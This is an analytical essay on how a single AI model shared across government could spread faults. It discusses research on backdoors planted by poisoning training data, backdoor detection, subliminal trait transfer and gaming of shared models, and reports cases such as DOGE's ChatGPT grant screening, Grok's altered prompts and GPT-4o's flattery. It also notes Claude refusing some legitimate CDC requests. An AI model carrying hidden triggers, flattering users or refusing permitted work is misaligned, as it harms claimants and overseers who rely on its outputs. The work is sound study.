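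Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous trigger, which made a model run an outsider's command on the user's computer. The behaviour persisted through ordinary later training on clean data. The trigger could be harmless-looking text that users would supply themselves, such as a file path containing a company's name. In a benefits office, the name of a town or an employer might work the same way.

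The studies' findings conflict on whether larger models are more vulnerable. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the share of test prompts that set off the behaviour at least once in 32 attempts rose from 13% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 93% in one with 4 billion. Graf and colleagues planted a general preference for one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that larger models kept less of it after later training. Perhaps ordinary training tends to remove a preference that affects many answers but not a rule about a rare trigger. Neither study tested this explanation. Both used models with at most 4 billion weights, so their results are a poor guide to the much larger models that governments buy.

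Hu and colleagues' main result also used more poisoned text, about 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which is about 240 times as much as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained. With about half a million tokens, the largest model still sometimes ran the command.

### Looking for a planted behaviour

Ordinary performance tests are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. Buyers therefore need a test for hidden behaviour that doesn't require them to know the trigger.

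Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for finding backdoors. Models tend to memorise parts of their training data, and backdoored models often memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner prompts the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, then checks whether any fragment changes the model's internal activity in ways typical of a trigger. Microsoft tested it on models with up to 14 billion weights and reports few false alarms. But the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft describes it as only one part of a defence.

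Other backdoors may leave fewer traces. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model's backdoor would show up when the model wrote freely. The model had a hidden tendency to write about Harry Potter, but it appeared in only one of 512 samples.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test so far in *ToxScreen*, building roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. In one task, which resembles an agency's decision, the model had to label requests as safe or unsafe, and a trigger made it label harmful ones safe. The 70-billion-weight model did so 96% of the time with the trigger and 8% without it. They inserted the backdoors by fine-tuning, usually with a tenth of the examples poisoned, so the result is more relevant to attacks by an insider or a contractor than to attacks by a stranger who posts comments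 online.

No method reliably found every backdoor. The most successful one tried about 24,000 candidate triggers and ranked them by their effect. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 comparisons, although the researchers had made sure it was on the list. The method would also miss a backdoor with no trigger word, such as one that made a model write negatively about a particular person whenever that person was mentioned. Scores on a test of truthfulness were a useful warning sign, since they sometimes moved by as much as 10% in backdoored models, even though the models' average scores barely changed.

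Microsoft's scanner and several of the methods in *ToxScreen* need the model's files. An agency that has downloaded a model can run these tools itself, but one that uses a commercial model over the internet has to rely on the vendor to check the model.

Researchers made all the backdoored models in these studies, and none of the studies reports one in a government office. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because few agencies could detect one. The motive exists, since intruders have already reached agencies through ordinary software suppliers, as they did with SolarWinds. The evidence on outdated law is closer to real use because the researchers tested commercial products, but they used invented questions rather than an agency's real files.

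### Traits that pass from one model to another

Developers often train a model on text written by another model because this is cheaper than paying people to write it. The obvious risk is that the second model copies the first one's visible mistakes. For example, if a large model's sample assessments average good and bad weeks, a small model trained on them will probably do the same.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found a less obvious risk called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that this worked only if teacher and student shared a base model, so that both started from the same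 weights. A plausible reason is that the teacher's preference slightly shifts which numbers it picks, and a student with the same weights can most easily imitate those shifts by acquiring the preference.

Checking training text for suspicious content may not stop a preference from passing from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student model was trained on a teacher model's accurate paraphrases of other text. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18 points when the text contradicted that preference.

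Nief and colleagues think the effect is fragile. In their experiments it disappeared when they retrained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains a small add-on and takes less compute. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt. However, *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that once a trait had reached a first student, it faded only slowly along a chain of further students. The paper also cites a study in which ordinary language carried a trait between models with different architectures, so the effect may not always require a shared base model.

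For now, the risk seems greatest within one vendor's range of models, or among agencies that fine-tune the same downloaded model and exchange training data. A government might think its specialised models for tax, benefits and immigration were independent when they had all learned from one teacher model. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a training method that substantially reduces the transfer of traits in models with up to 8 billion weights. But some preventive methods work only if the developer knows which trait to block, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

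### Applicants who learn what the model rewards

People outside government can exploit a shared model without changing its weights. An adviser who learns which phrases lead to favorable outputs can use them at every office that runs the model, spreading the cost of finding them over thousands of clients. With human officials, a phrase that impresses one may annoy another.

Hedden and Raghavan consider this objection to monoculture and find considerations on both sides. They cite a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which gaming one measure raises a candidate's score on that measure a lot, while real improvement raises every score a little. A single measure therefore makes gaming more attractive. But separate algorithms don't necessarily remove the temptation, because a candidate might do best by picking one firm and gaming its algorithm. Some of the extra control that separate algorithms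 give people is also unfair, because wealthier candidates can afford more applications.

They propose using an ensemble, which combines several algorithms' scores. Suppose a stock phrase adds 20 points to a claim's score with one model and nothing with nine others, while a detailed letter from a neurologist adds 5 points with all ten. If an office uses only the first model, the phrase raises the score four times as much as the letter. If it averages all ten, the phrase adds 2 points and the letter still adds 5. Averaging offers less protection if the same phrases tend to raise scores across the models.

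The argument about picking one firm matters less for benefits, because a claimant usually has only one agency to apply to. But it is harder there to tell gaming from honest advice. If the model averages good and bad weeks, an adviser who tells a man with clustered seizures to describe his worst four days is helping him get what he is owed. The agency might then take longer to notice the flaw, because the people best able to complain about it would have learned to word claims to avoid it.

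## How one change of instructions alters every decision

Anyone with the right login can change a model's instructions in a few minutes by writing in plain English, whereas planting a fault in its weights takes skill and access to the training data.

### What people can see when the instructions change

Suppose a central office manages the prompt that every benefits office uses for disability claims, and the software fetches the current text each time an official opens a claim. If someone at the central office, or at the contractor that maintains the system, adds a line that treats ten weeks without a seizure as recovery, the model receives that line with the next claim opened at any office. Nobody needs to retrain the model, install anything or tell the staff. Earlier claims keep their old results unless somebody reruns them, so two people with the same condition can get different answers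 because one applied the day before the change and the other the day after.

The official's screen looks the same as before, and she has nothing to compare the model's assessment with unless she remembers how it handled a similar claim last week. The claimant sees even less. He gets a letter whose reasons may sound sensible, since ten weeks without a seizure does sound like an improvement. His file may contain the model's assessment but probably not the prompt.

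A change to a reference document spreads less evenly. Many systems search the library of guidance for passages that seem relevant to a claim and give the model only those. A rewritten paragraph on epilepsy therefore affects only the claims for which the search finds it, and the office's overall refusal rate may hardly change. Such a change is also easy to mistake for routine work, because policy teams regularly update guidance.

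The vendor often decides when an agency moves to a new model version. An agency can usually request a specific dated version and keep it until the vendor retires it. If it requests the newest version instead, the model changes on the vendor's schedule, possibly in the middle of a working day. A person can read a new line in a prompt but not a new version's weights, and the vendor's release notes are unlikely to mention how the new version treats people whose illness comes and goes.

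### One question about a thousand grants

In the clearest government case so far, a staff member repeatedly put the same question to ChatGPT, and the answers helped to end most of a federal agency's grants. The case didn't involve a shared government system or a secret edit. The fullest account is *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* by McMahon (2026), the judge who decided the resulting lawsuit.

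The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds research and public projects in subjects such as history, literature and philosophy. Panels of experts review each application, staff make a recommendation, a council of private citizens reviews it, and the chair decides. The agency very rarely cancels a grant after that. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about two decades, could remember only a couple of cancellations, all because the recipient had broken the grant's terms.

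In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated the DEI connection of each grant made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or not applicable. On 12 March, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh arrived from the cost-cutting team DOGE. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel, including among those staff had rated "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The reply had to start with yes or no and give a reason in under 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI, and he didn't know how ChatGPT understood it.

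His spreadsheet of answers runs to about 1,160 rows. These are some of the grants that ChatGPT linked to DEI:

| Grant | Part of ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| Digitising radio recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | "sharing valuable cultural heritage" |
| A complete edition of the surviving inscribed laws of classical Rome | "contributes to understanding Roman history and law" |
| A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes | A summary of the project, followed by "#DEI" |
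| A pavilion for a full-size whale skeleton at a whaling museum | "inclusive and impactful experience" |
| A documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a mob killed Black Americans after the Civil War | "significantly impacted Black civil rights" |

Two projects about veterans come close to a controlled comparison. ChatGPT answered "No" for a programme in which veterans and other residents of West Texas would discuss books about war, but "Yes" for a discussion series about Chinese American veterans, because it would recognise their contributions.

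The wording of the question probably caused much of this. Almost anything in the humanities relates to culture or identity a little, so asking whether a project relates to DEI "at all" sets a very low bar, and a 120-character reply leaves little room to express doubt. ABC News' *2 DOGE staffers say 'no' regrets for people losing income* (2026) quotes another version of the prompt from the court filings, in which ChatGPT was asked to answer "from the perspective of someone looking to identify DEI grants". That wording nearly states which answer would be useful. McMahon suspects that ChatGPT was supplying reasons to satisfy its user. She may be right, but nobody seems to have run the same descriptions with a neutral question and a definition of DEI, so it's hard to separate the effect of the wording from that of the model.

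ChatGPT was also only one of several filters. Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality" and "gay" before he met the agency's leaders, and the final list combined his results with the staff's ratings. DOGE ended more than 1,400 grants, of which 1,057 had a DEI label. It ended the others, at least 340, mainly because the previous administration had awarded them. Cavanaugh testified that a grant related to DEI couldn't be on the list of grants to keep, so a "Yes" was enough to end a grant, though DOGE could also end one that got a "No". Only about 40 of the previous administration's grants survived, many of them for editing the papers of people like George Washington.

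*A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) therefore exaggerates when it calls ChatGPT's answers the basis for ending all 1,400 grants. DOGE wanted to end nearly all the grants and would probably have found most of them with keyword searches. Within three weeks of the first meeting, ChatGPT had given DOGE a written reason for cancelling grants that a keyword search might have missed, such as the one for Roman laws.

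### Who knew about the question

Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chair, received a spreadsheet with a column headed "DEI Rationale". Nobody told him that ChatGPT had written the rationales. In an email on 1 April, he asked Fox to spare any project whose rationale made clear that it had no DEI component, but conceded that the decision belonged to Fox and Cavanaugh, who refused. McDonald later testified that he didn't consider AI an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel, and when lawyers showed him some of the entries, he agreed that they made no sense.

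The recipients knew less than he did. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside the agency. One version said the agency was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda". It didn't mention DEI, ChatGPT or the recipient's project, so a historian of plastics had no way to know that she had lost her grant because of a one-line summary with a hashtag.

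A lawsuit revealed the prompt more than eight months after the letters went out. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record of the decision, none of which mentioned AI. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, which, together with the staff's testimony, showed how DOGE had used ChatGPT.

### The ruling of May 2026

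On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled against the government on three grounds. The cancellations violated the First Amendment because they punished people for viewpoints the administration disliked. They violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because DOGE had used race, religion, sex and other protected characteristics to choose which grants to cancel. And DOGE had no legal authority over the agency's grants.

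The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classifications that discriminated between viewpoints. McMahon rejected this. DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the test, and the government couldn't name a single grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with a "Yes". She concluded that an AI system's classifications become "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" when an agency adopts them in its official actions.

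Her reasoning should make it hard for an agency to blame a vendor for decisions the agency has adopted. But other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, and the facts made this case unusually easy. The question picked out disfavoured views, and Fox testified that he agreed with the answers. The case would be harder if an agency asked a fair question and never noticed that the answers were biased. McMahon's principle seems to cover that agency too, at least for deciding who made the classification. Whether the agency discriminated intentionally would be a separate question.

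Ascher, a lawyer who writes about government use of AI, notes that the exchange with ChatGPT gave the court direct evidence of motive, which is very rare in constitutional cases. Officials who dislike a subject don't usually put that in writing over and over. Some of the messages Fox and Cavanaugh sent on Signal, a messaging app, were deleted automatically, but the spreadsheets survived. An instruction to a model is therefore easier to prove than an understanding among colleagues, if somebody keeps a copy and a court can obtain it.

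McMahon declared the cancellations void, told the government to notify everyone affected and barred it from ending the grants again for similar reasons, but she didn't order it to pay the recipients immediately. An earlier order, in 2025, had provisionally suspended the cancellations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* explains that the court didn't order payment then either, because it believed that only a different court could do so. The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, told its members that the agency was refusing to release more funds while the case continued.

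Elizabeth Kadetsky, an English professor, had a $60,000 grant to write a book about a temple theft. According to her complaint, the agency required her to take a year's leave from her job. The grant was due to run from May 2025 to the end of April 2026, and the final ruling came a week after it would have ended.

The American Council of Learned Societies had already appealed in August 2025 against the dismissal of its other claims, which concerned staff cuts and programme closures at the agency. In September the appeals court refused to speed up the appeal.

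### Changes that vendors made by mistake

Vendors have also changed their models' behaviour for everyone at once, sometimes without meaning to. They have reported fairly precise times for several of these changes.

xAI runs a version of its Grok model that answers people publicly on the social network X. Early on 14 May 2025, somebody at the company changed its prompt without authorisation, and Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about things like baseball. The replies stopped within about a day. xAI said that the change had bypassed its normal review, and it promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring. It did not name the person responsible.

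The company also began to publish Grok's prompts, but this safeguard proved inadequate in July. Late on 7 July an update went live, and the next day Grok was praising Hitler. Many outsiders blamed a line in the published prompt that told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI said instead that the update had accidentally added some old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post that Grok was answering, so Grok imitated extremists. The bad instructions were live for 16 hours. Publishing a prompt is useful only if the published text is everything the model receives.

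On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, and a sample of users had liked it. A few expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and went ahead. By Sunday, complaints had convinced OpenAI that the model's behavior was a problem. That night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In a benefits office, the damage from a flattering model would be harder to notice, because the model would tend to agree with whatever the official already thought about the claimant.

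A later case took much longer to fix. From 5 August 2025, Anthropic accidentally sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for a different purpose, and the answers got worse. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine adjustment on 29 August made it more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16%. Anthropic's tests hadn't picked up the decline that users were complaining about. The company began to correct the routing on 4 September and took almost two more weeks to finish.

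| Change | How long before people noticed | How long before it was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Hours | About a day |
| Grok, July 2025 | Hours | 16 hours |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Two to three days | About four days |
| Claude Sonnet 4, August 2025 | Over three weeks | About six weeks |
| DOGE's question about grants, March 2025 | The cancellations at once, ChatGPT's part after more than eight months | 13 months after the letters, by court order |

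People noticed the Grok changes quickly because the replies were bizarre and anyone could read them. The Claude problem was patchy and looked like ordinary bad luck, so it lasted for weeks. Faults in decisions on benefit claims would be even harder to notice, because each decision is private and most claimants have no other to compare with their own.

The number of decisions that a bad instruction alters is roughly

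$$r \times f \times (D + R)$$

where *r* is the number of decisions a day, *f* is the share that the instruction changes, *D* is the number of working days before anyone notices and *R* is the number of working days it then takes to reverse. At 400 claims a day, a line that changes 5% of them and lasts as long as Grok's did in July alters about 20 decisions. One that lasts 13 months alters about 5,400.

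A vendor with good monitoring can shorten *D*. For the grants, most of the delay was in *R*, because the recipients knew immediately that they had lost their money. xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic all wanted to undo their changes as soon as they understood them, while the American government spent a year defending its own in court. A line that can be deleted quickly may therefore still last a long time if the person who controls the prompt wants it there. A government may even press a vendor for a change, and American purchasing rules now cover ideological content in models.

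### How long it takes to turn a court system

American immigration courts give a good idea of how long a determined government needs to get different decisions from human officials, because their judges have little protection from government pressure.

TRAC counts 279 immigration judges who resigned or lost their jobs during the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, about 38% of the 735 serving at the end of fiscal year 2024. Under President Biden, an average of 5% left each year. The government hired 192 permanent judges in fiscal year 2026 and brought in 53 temporarily. Judges granted asylum in 32% of cases at the end of Biden's term and in 5.5% in June 2026.

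The change took about 17 months and was easy to see. After the dismissals, the courts' output fell to about 8,800 asylum decisions a month in late 2025, and it did not pass 14,000 until the new judges arrived. The government had to recruit and pay those judges, and TRAC could publish figures on each judge with enough cases. If a single model had decided these claims, an instruction to read the law more strictly could have taken effect overnight, with no vacancies and no drop in output.

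But replacing judges explains only part of the fall. The grant rate had been above 50% earlier in Biden's term, so about two-fifths of the total decline came before the new administration took office. Most of the judges who served throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026 also became stricter, and the median increase in their denial rates was 28 percentage points.

A rough calculation supports this. Judges who were already serving before the change of administration made up 43% of those who decided asylum cases in fiscal year 2026. If they had kept granting 32% of claims and the new judges had granted none, the overall rate would have been about 14%, assuming equal caseloads. The actual rate was less than half that. The judges who left may have been more lenient than those who stayed, which would explain some of the difference, as would new policies and changes in who applied. But it's hard to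 explain a rate that low unless many of the remaining judges also denied more claims.

The data can't show why they did, though some may have noticed what happened to their colleagues. Having hundreds of separate decision-makers didn't prevent them from shifting together. It is probably a better safeguard when their jobs are secure. Disability judges are much harder to discipline, and new training and feedback changed their decisions much less.

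NEH staff also slowed the cancellations a little. They had rated the grants as instructed, but their ratings would have kept many that DOGE wanted to cancel, and McDonald argued for some of the others. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE worked fast to stop government employees from "dragging their feet on cancellations". After the letters went out, the agency's chief information officer told one recipient that DOGE had cancelled the award and that staff hadn't known it was happening. None of this saved the grants, but it helped the plaintiffs prove who had made the decision.

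Fast change is sometimes desirable. Voters elect governments partly to change policy, and officials who can delay an unlawful order can also delay a lawful one. If a minister had a good reason to treat clustered seizures more generously, a new prompt could help every claimant by the next morning. A later government could also restore an old prompt in an afternoon, whereas it would have to recruit and train judges again to return to the asylum grant rate of 2024.

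## Who can change or withdraw the model

A central office can rewrite its own prompt, but the company that trained the model and the government that pays for it can make bigger changes. A government can set conditions on what it buys, ask for a special version or ban a supplier. The American government can also try to use the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to compel a company to supply it. The vendor can train the next version differently, block certain requests, forbid certain uses in its terms or stop serving the customer. An employee or intruder with enough access could do some of this without telling anyone, as somebody at xAI did in changing Grok's prompt in May 2025.

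### Purchasing rules on "woke AI"

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". The first, truth-seeking, is that a model should answer accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, is that a model shouldn't favour dogmas, of which the order's main example is DEI, and that developers shouldn't deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless users ask for them or can easily see them. If an agency cancelled a contract because the vendor had broken these terms, the vendor would have to pay for removing the model.

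The order addresses a real problem, since some leading models lean to one side on policy questions and voters can't remove a vendor. But it describes the problem almost entirely in terms of one side's views. A model that repeated the governing party's dogmas would also violate the neutrality principle, though it's less clear that the government would enforce the principle in that case.

GSA, the government's purchasing agency, turned the order into a contract clause, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026 after two rounds of public comment. *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA cut the list of principles and removed the term "unbiased AI principles" from most of the text. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, which is close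 to the order's wording on truth-seeking. Much less of the neutrality principle remains. The government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and ask contractors for documents and testing methods connected with the principles.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the cuts with "Hallelujah" and said they reflected how unworkable the requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, also called the clause a significant improvement, but thinks an official could still use its broad wording to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias, but objects that nobody has defined "ideological content", so the government could apply the label to whatever it dislikes.

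Suppose a model summarizes a benefit claim from a man whose employer dismissed him after he had a seizure at work, and the summary notes that the dismissal may have been unlawful discrimination. Evaluators might disagree about whether that note is a relevant fact about his work history or ideology that nobody asked for. A vendor that wanted to avoid the argument could train its model to omit such remarks. The change would reach every agency using that version, even though no official had ordered it and no agency had changed its prompt.

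### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Vendors also set terms of use, and two of Anthropic's led to a ban in 2026. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024 under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target by itself. In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

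Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. The Pentagon held that the law already limits what the military may do and that a supplier shouldn't add its own limits. On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept this position. If Amodei refused, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would exclude it from certain government work, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The first threat implied that Claude was too dangerous to use, and the second that the military couldn't do without it.

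Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using the company's technology, though departments such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal determination followed on 3 March, and within days a memo gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Yet on 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, sent Amodei a new draft contract and told him, "I think we are very close here."

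### How quickly agencies gave Claude up

On the day of Trump's post, GSA suspended every Anthropic model on USAi, so one decision removed Claude for every agency on that platform. The government's personnel office blocked it too. State Department staff were told in an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Northern District of California found that eight civilian agencies had ordered an end to their use of Claude because of the post, most of them within hours. Five more took interim steps.

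None of these agencies had to conclude that Claude was bad at its work. A president would have found it much harder to get hundreds of officials to stop relying on a trusted colleague.

The speed also suggests that most of the agencies didn't depend much on Claude. Their own lawyers described the decisions as "choosing amongst optional AI models". The military was more dependent, because it and its contractors had built Claude into national security systems. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported on 25 September that the Pentagon was still removing Claude, more than three weeks after the 180 days would have run out. The difficulty of the work may not be the only reason for the delay, since a court had suspended part of the ban in late March.

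Lin's order gives no total for what replacing Claude cost the agencies, but it describes some of the work. Staff at the health department had to find out what depended on Claude and look for alternatives. One contractor moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model, and trade associations told the court that their members needed to re-engineer products they sold to the government. The accounts of contractors' work come from Anthropic and from trade associations that supported it in court, so they may emphasise the disruption. The new model may also interpret the same rules differently, which would be hard to notice.

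A benefits agency that used Claude to assess all of its 100,000 claims a year would receive about 49,000 claims in 180 days. While those claims arrived, the agency would have to test another model and rewrite its prompts, or find enough officials to decide the claims by hand. A government that dependent on one vendor would be slower to ban it, so the vendor would have more bargaining power than Anthropic had. If the government banned the vendor anyway, the ban would do much more damage.

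### What the vendor could still change

According to testimony that the government didn't rebut, Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model already installed on the Pentagon's systems, and it can't see what the military asks it. This is evidence against the warning in Michael's four-page assessment that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The two restrictions in the contract were promises by the customer that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. To change how Claude behaved, Anthropic would have had to train and deliver a new model, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it.

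The government later put less weight on interference during an operation and more on the risk that Anthropic would "poison" a future version. This risk is harder to dismiss, because tests can miss behaviour deliberately hidden in a model. But Lin noted that many suppliers of military software could try to slip something into an update, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Replacing Claude therefore leaves much the same risk with a different company, unless the government has some reason to trust that company more.

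Agencies that use a vendor's ordinary commercial service are more exposed than the military was. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can resemble requests for help with a biological weapon. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and the record contains no sign of malice. The commercial version also has safeguards that can intervene during use, whereas the only monitoring safeguard on the government version can't affect the model's behaviour. A filter meant for the general public could similarly block the work of a benefits office that bought the commercial service, even if the office had no dispute with the vendor.

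### Two rulings on the ban

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the dispute went before two courts. Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, not at a company arguing openly over a contract. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from all dealings with the company. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means.

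The other case went directly to a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict. On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one.

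The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) applies a 2018 law with a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to disrupt or deny its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as quoted in *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) from the AI news blog Bot Mutiny. The restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" and would need new versions, so the lack of a remote off switch didn't settle the matter.

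The majority also relied on a dispute over the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, and the majority thought this had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin gave the dispute little weight because Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company didn't object to that use.

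| | California, August | D.C. Circuit, September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Does it take a hostile or covert act? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| When Anthropic should have had a hearing | Before the designation | Afterwards was acceptable, given the urgency |
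| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

The courts disagree less about the law than the outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. They mainly disagree about motive, which can't be determined from the timing because the refusal and the public criticism came at the same time. Lin's best evidence is that the Pentagon had worked under the same restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk, and that Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics when they announced the ban. The evidence against Lin's view is that Hegseth had required the "any lawful use" term in all of the department's AI contracts in January, before the final confrontation.

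Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should mean deliberate subversion by deceptive means, because it appears in a list with words such as "sabotage". She thought Congress hadn't meant the law to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She added that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being called a national security threat.

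CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) makes a similar criticism. CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, but the majority's reasoning does seem to apply well beyond Anthropic. Every major vendor trains its model to refuse some requests. If doing that openly counts as manipulation, the Pentagon could probably make a case against any of them, and a vendor that wants the Pentagon's business has a reason to train a model that refuses less. Contractors may be cautious as well. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

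On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of defence work, but Lin's ruling allows civilian agencies to use it.

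### Whether an obedient model serves democracy

Supporters of the ban have a serious argument about who should be in charge, because voters can choose and replace the president but not Anthropic's executives, who could decide next year to forbid something else. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke at a May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines". In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer, who filed a brief for the government, argues that a vendor creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a system the military relies on. He accepts that courts should still review national security decisions.

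The same argument applies to civilian agencies. If a government promised voters stricter disability rules and parliament passes them, a model that applies the new rules immediately is more faithful to those voters than officials who keep applying the old ones.

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein worries that AI systems that carry out the president's wishes throughout the government could remove a practical limit on presidential control without any change in the law. Under the unitary executive theory, the American president is entitled to control the whole executive branch. But no president can supervise two million civilian employees, so those employees have always had some independence in practice.

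The limit is useful because the law binds presidents and ministers too. A minister who wants ten weeks without a seizure to count as recovery may need to change a regulation, which usually means publishing a proposal and defending it. Adding a line to the model's prompt could have the same effect without a public proposal to defend. If officials had to apply the new reading themselves, some might ask whether it was legal, refuse to follow it or tell a journalist.

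Suppose that each official who receives an unlawful instruction has a small chance *q* of refusing it and alerting somebody outside the agency. If *n* officials decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each of 300 officials independently has a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. Copies of one model would all tend to respond in the same way, so 300 copies might raise the alarm no more often than one.

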